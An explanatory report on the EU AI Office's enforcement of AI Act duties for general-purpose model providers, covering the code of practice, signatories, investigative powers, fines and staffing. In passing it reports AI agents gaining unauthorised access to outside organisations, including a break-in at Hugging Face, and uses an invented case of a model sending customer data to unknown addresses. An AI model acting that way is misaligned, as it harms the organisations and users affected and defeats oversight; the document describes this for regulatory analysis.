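# Staffing the EU AI Office to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI, and the role of civil society in drafting codes of practice

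## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI, the AI Office and the code of practice

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Most of its text concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool for sorting job applications, and national authorities supervise most of those. A separate chapter covers the large language models and similar technology that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI train and that other firms build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole authority over these models. It acts through its AI Office, which has had the power to investigate and fine the companies since 2 August 2026. A code of practice, which companies can choose whether to sign, sets out most of what they must do in practice.

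### Models, providers and systemic risk

The Act, in Springlex's online edition (*Article 51*), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and that other developers can integrate into many different systems or applications, regardless of how the company puts it on the market. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines use a rough minimum of 10^23 computing operations in training.

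A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* covers public bodies as well as companies and applies "whether for payment or free of charge".

Providers whose models carry systemic risk have heavier duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The site defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models,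 so the threshold rises as the leading companies' models improve. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a recent example of the kind of danger legislators had in mind, in which an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, in July 2026.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the more heavily regulated class if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion)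 floating-point operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

A threshold based on computation is practical because a company can estimate the figure before training starts, and nobody needs to agree on what the model can do. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros and counted only a handful of companies developing such models. But computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms can achieve the same performance with less computation, which is why the Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. A regulator can easily add up operations, but it needs people who can test models to decide that a smaller one is just as dangerous.

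### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out:

- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including how the company trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give firms that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
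- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the wishes of rightsholders who have reserved their works from data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties in the first two points if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, unless the model has systemic risk. The copyright policy and the public summary are compulsory for all providers.

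Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, adds four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity.

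These broad duties require a company to test its model but do not specify which tests to run, how many, or what result should stop a release. Terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" leave the hard choices for someone to make later.

### The AI Office

The European Commission (2024) set up the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, before the AI Act became law. It wanted the Office to follow advances in AI models, stay in touch with scientists and take a leading part in testing and enforcement. The Office sits in the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, known as DG CONNECT. Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that the Commission had restructured an existing AI unit to create the Office and put Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, in charge.

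The AI Office now has six units and two advisers, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Two of the units matter most for general-purpose models. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, says that the AI Safety unit identifies the systemic risks of very capable models and works on ways to test and mitigate them, and that the Regulation and Compliance unit coordinates the application of the Act with the member states and contributes to investigations and sanctions. These two units have about half of the Office's staff, according to figures that a Commission official gave Soares in July 2026. The other four deal with robotics, innovation policy, health and the use of AI for social ends, so the Office is responsible for encouraging Europeans to use AI as well as for regulating the companies that provide it.

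The AI Office is a function of the Commission rather than a free-standing regulator. Under the Act's definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, any reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Office can therefore draw on the Commission's powers and needs no other institution to adopt its decisions, but it has no budget or recruitment of its own. The Commission decides how many posts the Office gets, what they are for, and when to prioritise a case against a large American company. The Commission itself depends on the EU's annual budget, which the European Parliament and the Council (made up of member-state governments) must approve.

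In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the Commission should give the AI Office adequate human, financial and technical resources, including enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. They put this in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, and made it subject to the budget procedure. A recital creates no duty by itself, so the Commission could leave the Office short of staff without breaking any article of the Act.

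The same amending law extends the Office's supervision to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on that of another company in the same corporate group. National authorities stay in charge of such systems in some sectors.

### Why the law relies on a code

EU product laws usually leave the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These take years to write, and *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, an explainer from the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, gave August 2027 as the earliest expected date for standards on general-purpose models, two years after the duties began to apply. Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice in the meantime. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to draw them up, and civil society organisations, industry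 and academics "may support the process". This is a form of co-regulation, in which legislators set the goals and private parties help to write the working rules under public supervision.

The Commission must then assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Act originally also allowed the Commission to approve a code through a binding decision called an implementing act. Under the amended paragraph that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, the Commission publishes an assessment of the code's adequacy and keeps its results under review.

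The code for general-purpose models, from here on simply the Code, came out on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency** contains a standard form on which a provider documents its model.
- **Copyright** turns the duty to have a copyright policy into specific practices, such as respecting rightsholders' reservations and running a complaints channel.
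- **Safety and Security** applies only to models with systemic risk and is much the longest. Signatories commit to a written framework for managing risk and to a report on each model, and they must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

A company that signs the Code of Practice gains a simpler way to prove that it obeys the law. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code.

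Lawyers have sometimes described the benefit of signing the code more strongly than the Act does. The French law firm UGGC Avocats writes in *AI Act* (2025) that signatories should enjoy a presumption of compliance. Article 53 reserves that presumption for harmonised standards and provides only that companies "may rely on" codes to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists. The Office therefore remains free to ask whether a signatory has done what it signed up to. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) also describes signing only as a signal of intent to adhere.

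A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. It must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. UGGC Avocats report that the Commission has announced stricter checks for such companies. These checks also make more work for officials, who can compare signatories against one common text but must judge each non-signatory's own scheme from scratch.

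### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed Safety and Security only | xAI |
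| Not signed | Meta; Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek |

The list of signatories has become shorter since 1 August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies. The Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear on its page, but this delay cannot explain why names have disappeared. The list still includes most of the companies that train the largest Western models, which are the companies that matter for the safety chapter.

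xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, must prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025 and, as Soares reports, had still not signed a year later. Confusion is possible here, because Meta did sign a different code in July 2026. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, announced that decision as the company's head of public policy in Europe. The document he refers to deals with labelling images, video and text that come from AI, and it has no bearing on how Meta tests or documents its models.

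### The timetable, and two questions

The rules took effect in stages. KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards, gives the date of entry into force in *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024). IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, gives the dates for general-purpose models in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

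- **1 August 2024:** the AI Act enters into force.
- **10 July 2025:** the Commission publishes the Code.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties of model providers begin to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** the AI Office can enforce those duties for new models.
- **2 August 2027:** enforcement extends to models that were already on the market when the duties began.

For a year, providers had legal duties that nobody could enforce against them. That year is over, and the remaining questions are whether the AI Office has the people, money and technical skill to do its job, and how much public-interest groups shaped the Code on which the Office relies. The Act gives these groups only a supporting role in the drafting process.

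The AI Office's staffing and civil society's role in drafting codes of practice are linked because a code binds in practice only if someone can check compliance with it. A children's rights group or an AI safety organisation may spend months winning a stricter clause on risk assessment, but the clause will change little if no official has the time or training to see that a company's report falls short of it. A large and skilled staff cannot make up for a weak code either, since a company that has followed a code the Commission found adequate will have a good answer to most of the Office's complaints.

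## What the AI Office has to do to enforce the rules

Checking whether a company complies with the Code, or with the law behind it, involves several jobs that need different people. Officials have to notice a problem, ask the company the right questions, test the model if the answers fall short, determine what the company must change, and write a decision that will hold up in court.

An invented case shows how these jobs connect. A Dutch firm builds a customer-service assistant on a large model from an American provider. The assistant starts sending customer data to internet addresses that nobody told it to use. The firm asks the provider whether it ever tested the model for such behaviour, but the provider sends only two paragraphs of sales material.

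Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act give the Commission its powers over providers, and Article 101 covers fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (the implementing regulation) adds the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the powers began to apply.

Officials also need to know when the model was released, because models released before August 2025 are exempt from enforcement until August 2027. A provider could therefore argue that its current model is only an update of an older one. To assess that claim, an official would have to understand how the company trained both models.

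### How a case starts

The Office may find the problem itself. Companies must notify the European Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. Since August 2025, the Office has also held "technical compliance dialogues", in which staff informally review a provider's risk work. In its published answers on the Act, the Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This monitoring requires staff who can see what is missing from a company's safety report, because no case begins if they miss the problem. For example, a provider may have tested its model only with all safeguards switched on, or given it too few attempts at a difficult task.

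The Dutch firm has another route under Article 89, which gives downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, a right to complain to the Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the firm fills in and signs a form, explains why it counts as a downstream provider, gives reasons and evidence, and emails everything in any official EU language. It then receives a reference number. If its complaint leads to formal proceedings, the implementing regulation also entitles it to comment before the Commission closes them.

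The firm has good reasons to hesitate to complain. It cannot do so anonymously, and the provider can read the file when it defends itself. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case. PPC Land expects the commercial risk to affect how often companies use the complaint channel. That seems right, because a firm whose whole product runs on one model may prefer to change supplier quietly.

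The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* presents the Whistleblower Tool, which lets employees and others with a professional connection to a provider report anonymously. Officials can send the source follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Following up on a report takes care as well as technical knowledge. If only five people at a company saw a test result, a clumsy question to the company about it could expose the person who reported it.

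The third new channel, the Complaint Tool, is open to any individual or organisation, but it covers only AI systems under the Office's own supervision. PPC Land reports that the Commission tells users not to submit complaints about Articles 53 to 55 there. A consumer group or AI safety organisation that thinks a provider's risk assessment is inadequate therefore has no form for reporting this, unless it also runs a product built on the model. This gives the groups that argued over the wording of the Code a weaker formal position in its enforcement than a company that sells a chatbot built on the model. They can still write to the Office or publish their findings.

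The scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 when it suspects that a model poses a risk at EU level. It can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

Staff at the Office must then sort the tips and complaints they receive, identifying which concern a provider's legal duties and which are urgent. A tip about an unreported security breach may arrive in the same week as a hundred complaints about chatbots giving wrong answers.

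### Asking for information

If the Office takes up the Dutch firm's complaint, its first formal step will usually be a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require the provider to keep, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. Before sending it, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, a more formal version of the talks described above.

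Officials need to request specific records that they can check, such as the logs of every test in which the model contacted an outside address, with the settings and the number of attempts. If they only ask the provider to describe its safety testing, the answer will probably mostly repeat its marketing material. Writing a specific request requires someone who knows how companies run such tests and what records they leave.

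Reading the answer is harder still. A large provider can send thousands of pages, and its lawyers may answer on its behalf, although the company remains responsible for what they send. The Commission can fine a provider for misleading it, but that threat has little force if nobody at the Office can tell that a set of results leaves out the failed runs.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission used this power within a month of receiving it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced the step in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported that the Commission was demanding information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

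A law-firm note on the legal news site Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests:

- **Safety and security.** These asked how companies protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor use of the models after release. The recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.
- **Training data and copyright.** These went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal compliance talks with the Office. The companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

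Sources differ slightly on how many companies received requests. Mondaq counts more than 30 in the copyright set alone, but the Commission's own figure, reported in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), is safer: more than 30 across both subjects. Borak (2026), writing for the news service MLex, adds that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on their duties under Article 55, so the two sets may have overlapped.

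Mätzler says that the Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late, because Borak's article on the requests appeared on 26 August. The later date was a Saturday, and it probably comes from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which Boursorama says appeared that weekend.

It is less clear whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, also spoke of "simple requests" when he declined to name the recipients, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Mondaq, however, calls the requests legally binding. The word "simple" can have a technical meaning in EU law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the Office ask for information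 about certain AI systems either by simple request, which the company may ignore, or by binding decision.

Article 91 draws no such distinction for models. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Going by the text, Mondaq is right about requests to model providers, and the title of a letter cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes. But the title was a careless choice if the Commission meant to compel an answer, because a company fined for staying silent could tell a court that the Commission had led it to believe the reply was optional.

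The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the recipients. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the Office had sent both companies requests after their AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside organisations in the summer. The companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. These subjects match the first August set so closely that she was probably talking about the same letters, although the Office may have sent more in the meantime.

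Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, Bot Mutiny reports. The incidents happened during testing and came to light in July, before the Office could enforce the rules. The Act's definition also leaves out models that a company uses only for research and development before release. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale. The Office would have to settle this question before imposing a fine, but it can request information without doing so, because Article 91 requires only that the information be necessary for assessing compliance.

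Press reports up to mid-October 2026 describe requests and talks but do not mention an opened proceeding, a model evaluation or a fine. On 2 December, Mätzler was still writing about the August letters as the event providers should learn from. This is only weak evidence that nothing else has happened, because neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation obliges the Commission to tell the public about fines on model providers. Article 101 only provides for it to inform the AI Board.

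### Testing the model

If the American provider's answers do not settle the question, the Office can test the model itself after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this on two grounds. The Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office does not have to request information first on the second ground, which could save weeks in an urgent case.

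The Commission then adopts a decision demanding access. The Act mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program send questions to a model and receive its answers, and source code. Under the implementing regulation, access may also extend to the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, and to the computers that host it. Officials may ask to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, and may ask for everything that the provider's own employees can see.

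In the Dutch case, testers using an ordinary API can test the model only with the provider's filters in place. They can see that the assistant sends data to a strange address, but they may be unable to tell whether the model generally tends to do this or whether one filter failed. With the weights, they can run the model without its filters, adjust it, and look for abilities it does not show in response to normal questions.

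The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. It may also set minimum speeds, which matter because testing an AI agent can take many thousands of exchanges with the model, and a slow connection could make the test useless. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise the provider might learn which weakness the Office suspects and fix that one before anyone investigates further.

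The person who drafts the decision therefore has to get the details right. An official who forgets to ask for a version without safety filters will end up evaluating the filters instead of the underlying model, and if the decision does not specify the exact version, the provider may supply a newer model than the one that caused the problem. Officials also have to notice if the provider breaks the rule against imposing constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

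The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, draw on a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the service under the EU's procurement rules. It must assess each expert's independence by looking at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object in writing. Experts must also have adequate security, because anyone who steals the weights of a leading model can run it without the provider's controls.

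Outside experts reduce the amount of testing that officials do themselves, but the Office still has to choose the experts, define the task and judge the result. If the testers find no dangerous behaviour, the model may be safe, or they may not have looked hard enough. If they do find some, they must be able to reproduce it, because the provider's engineers will try to reproduce it too.

Citing the German technology site Heise, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models.

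### Dialogue, corrective measures and commitments

Article 93 covers what the provider must do once the Office has found a problem. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission can request that the provider comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, that it restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before making any of these requests, the Office may hold another structured dialogue. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition cases, in which companies often avoid a finding that they broke the law by promising to change their behaviour.

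In the Dutch case, the provider might offer to block unexpected outgoing connections and to hire an outside evaluator for its next release. That offer could be excellent or nearly worthless. The provider's engineers know how the blocking works and where it fails, so the Office needs someone on its side who can ask what happens when the model hides the data inside an ordinary web search. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues yield only "vague assurances", other providers will conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation.

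Binding commitments let the Office avoid a court case, but they also require years of supervision. The Commission can reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the original decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly. To use that power, it must keep checking that the provider is meeting its commitments after the case has closed, while the provider continues to change its models.

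If the Commission orders a model withdrawn, a provider that runs it on its own servers can switch off access in Europe within hours. But if the provider has published the weights for anyone to download, copies will stay on other people's computers. A withdrawal would also stop the Dutch firm's product, along with those of perhaps thousands of other firms that have done nothing wrong. Officials have to weigh that damage against the risk, so they need to know something about how businesses use the model as well as about the model itself.

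The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including a bar on making the model available, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight, but a small team would have to assemble that evidence in days. A provider could also argue that a power to keep a product off the market needs a clearer basis in the Act itself than Article 101, which authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for its proceedings.

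### Fines and the right to reply

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. He also notes that the 3% limit is lower than those in the EU's data protection law (4%) and its Digital Services Act (6%), which regulates online platforms.

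The Commission can impose a fine when a provider has, intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer a request for information, or given incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- refused access for an evaluation.

The same maximum applies to all four. Christoph states that a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, applies to providers that refuse information or access, but Article 101 contains no such provision. According to Mondaq, those figures are in Article 99(5), which concerns false information about AI systems. If the penalty for withholding information were much lower, a company with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to say nothing.

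A failed test is not enough to prove intent or negligence. The Office also has to show what people at the company knew or should have known, for instance from internal messages in which an engineer warned about the problem before release. Articles 91 and 92 do not let officials enter a provider's offices to look for such messages, so they have to request them and hope the company hands them over, or hear about them from a whistleblower.

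Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, which set out the case against it. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages. Annexes with supporting evidence do not count towards the limit, so the full response can be far longer. When setting the fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

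The provider also has a right to see the evidence, which creates a lot of work. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, under confidentiality terms that the Commission sets. Neither the provider nor its advisers can see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. In the Dutch case, the file might include the Dutch firm's contracts, test reports from outside experts and material from the provider's competitors. Officials may have to assess each disputed document individually and give its owner a week to object before they release it. This work doesn't require knowledge of AI, but the Commission could lose the case if officials make a mistake.

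The Commission has five years from the infringement, or from the end of a continuing one, to impose a fine. Requests for information, demands for model access and invitations to a structured dialogue each restart this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the matter spends in court. That gives lawyers ample time, but a provider may replace its model within a year, and a fine in 2031 would do little for the Dutch firm's customers.

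### Defending the decision in court

A provider facing a large fine will probably appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under Article 101, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them as well as check whether the Commission followed the law. The limitation period for imposing penalties stops running while the case is pending. Once the decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the fine.

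At this point any earlier shortcut can become a ground of appeal. The provider can argue that the request for information was unclear, that an expert had a conflict of interest, or that the test used conditions no real customer would meet. Article 94 also guarantees model providers the procedural rights that EU market surveillance law gives other companies. The Commission's lawyers must explain to judges, who are not engineers, why a test result shows a risk to the public. They can do that only if the people who ran the test kept proper records and are still available. If the main evaluator left two years earlier for a job at an AI company, the Commission will have to defend work that nobody on its side fully understands.

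### The additional duties since July 2026

Since the Digital Omnibus, the Office also supervises AI systems that companies build on their own models. It would therefore supervise a chatbot from the American provider, while the Dutch authorities would still supervise the Dutch firm's assistant. The European Parliament and Council also gave the Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines. PPC Land's list of these platforms and search engines includes Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and Google Search.

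National authorities still oversee some of the systems that companies build on their own models: those connected with products such as machinery or medical devices, certain systems in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office oversees the rest, which vary widely. PPC Land points out that complaints about ranking systems, automated advertising auctions and tools that generate advertisements on the platforms now go to one office in Brussels instead of 27 national ones. From 2 December 2026 the law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Experts in dangerous biology or cyberattacks have no particular training for such cases.

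The Office's powers over these systems are stronger in several ways than its powers over models:

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the Office's supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Provider must answer | Voluntary if a simple request, compulsory if a decision |
| Inspection of premises | Not in Articles 91 and 92 | Officials may enter, copy records, question staff and seal rooms |
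| Daily penalties | Article 101 mentions them but sets no rate | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
| Recovery of costs | No provision in Article 101 | Office may charge the company for enforcement in cases of non-compliance |
| Publication | No duty in Article 101 | Office must publish decisions on non-compliance and binding commitments |

The same company may therefore face on-site inspections over its chatbot but only written requests over the model inside it. When a problem could lie in either, the Office will need to decide early which set of powers to use, and it is not allowed to use one set to get around the limits of the other.

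Some of the new tasks have deadlines or bring continuing work. When a national authority asks the Office to look into a suspected infringement, the Office must say within four months whether it will act and give reasons if it will not. Once the reporting rules apply, providers of high-risk systems under the Office's supervision must report serious incidents to it. The Office is also responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they go on sale. Accredited testing bodies will do the checks and the companies will pay them, but the Commission must supervise those bodies.

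When the AI Office enforces the rules against platforms, it also has to coordinate with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act against the same companies. According to a recital in the Omnibus, officials may use information collected under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. So the Commission could already hold a document that proves a breach of the AI Act and still have to ask the company for it again.

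The steps of an investigation call for the following skills:

| Step | Skill needed | Consequence if the skill is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and sorting complaints | Reading safety reports critically; protecting sources | Serious warnings go unnoticed, or a whistleblower loses anonymity |
| Request for information | Knowing which tests companies run and which records they keep | The provider answers a vague question with a vague reply |
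| Model evaluation | Hands-on testing of advanced models; secure computing | The Office tests the wrong version, misses a danger or loses secret material |
| Structured dialogue and commitments | Engineering judgement combined with negotiation | The Commission accepts a fix that does not work |
| Corrective or interim measures | Risk assessment; knowledge of the businesses that use the model | The order comes too late or does needless damage to other companies |
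| Fine | Investigation, drafting and management of confidential files | The Commission cannot prove negligence, or a procedural error undoes the case |
| Defence in court | Litigation supported by the people who did the tests | Judges reduce or cancel the fine |
| Supervision of AI systems and platforms | Knowledge of platforms, consumer protection and product rules | New cases take staff away from the supervision of models |

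## How many staff and how much money the Office has, and how much it needs

The AI Office had about 145 staff when it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. About 35 to 40 worked in the AI Safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models, and about as many worked in the Regulation and Compliance unit. Published figures for the number of people doing this work vary a good deal, mainly because they cover different groups.

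### How many people work there

The earliest staff count is in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), which called the Office "massively understaffed". Axel Voss is a German member of the European Parliament who followed the AI Act for his political group during the negotiations. The next figure is in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in September 2025 by Transformer, an online publication about AI.

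The nearest thing to an official breakdown is Henna Virkkunen's answer to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Pisonero Hernández reported her answer in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Journalists published several more staff counts around 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, counted the staff of the unit for advanced models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted the two enforcement units together. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article, took its total from a Commission official. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter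 #112*, repeated a figure from the New York Times.

| Date | Whole Office | Staff on the AI Act or on advanced models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 implementing the Act | Voss |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | No figure | 36 in the unit for advanced models | Stan |
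| End of July 2026 | No figure | 71 in the two enforcement units together | Politis |
| Around 1 August 2026 | No figure | 37 in the AI Safety unit | tportal |
| Early August 2026 | About 145 | About 35 on the most powerful models | Dagens PS |
| Late September 2026 | No figure | About 40 in the AI Safety unit | Uuk |

The staff totals for the whole Office include people who work on robotics, health and innovation policy. They also include support staff, since the European Commission lists administrative assistants alongside technology specialists and lawyers.

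Voss's figure of 30 covers staff hired specifically to implement the AI Act. The closest match in 2026 is the 71 people in the two enforcement units, so that group has probably more than doubled in about 19 months. Comparing his 30 with the 36 in the safety unit would wrongly suggest that almost nothing has changed. Still, the growth is slower than the Commission had led people to expect. Voss recalls a promise in December 2023 of 80 additional staff for the Act, and two and a half years later the two units had 71 people in all.

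The Office as a whole also fell behind its own plan. According to Transformer, in September 2025 it intended to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to at least 160. In August 2026 it had about 145. It may have recruited fewer people than planned, or recruited all 35 and lost about 15 others.

The numbers for the safety unit are harder to reconcile. Virkkunen's "over 40" came before the press counts of 36 and 37, so growth cannot explain the gap. Some people may have left in the meantime. tportal names one former member, Wout Schellaert, who joined the Commission in early 2025. Virkkunen may also have counted trainees, or recruits who had not yet started. The difference of about five people is more than a tenth of the unit, but a round figure of 40 is accurate enough for judging what the unit can do.

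Virkkunen said that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That means at least 21 people if the unit has 41. People trained in cybersecurity are well placed to examine whether a model can break into computer systems, but less so to judge whether it could help a terrorist make a pathogen. The headcount excludes help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports DG CONNECT. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

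### The 53 posts and the 38 posts

*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the Office planned to hire 53 more people. In July 2026 the news agency AP reported that it was adding 38. Both numbers come from the same plan, so the lower figure does not mean the plan was cut.

The plan is in a financial statement attached to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposal (2025), the first version of the amending law. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time equivalents, each equal to one person working full time for a year. It expected to cover 15 by reassigning existing Office staff and to recruit the other 38.

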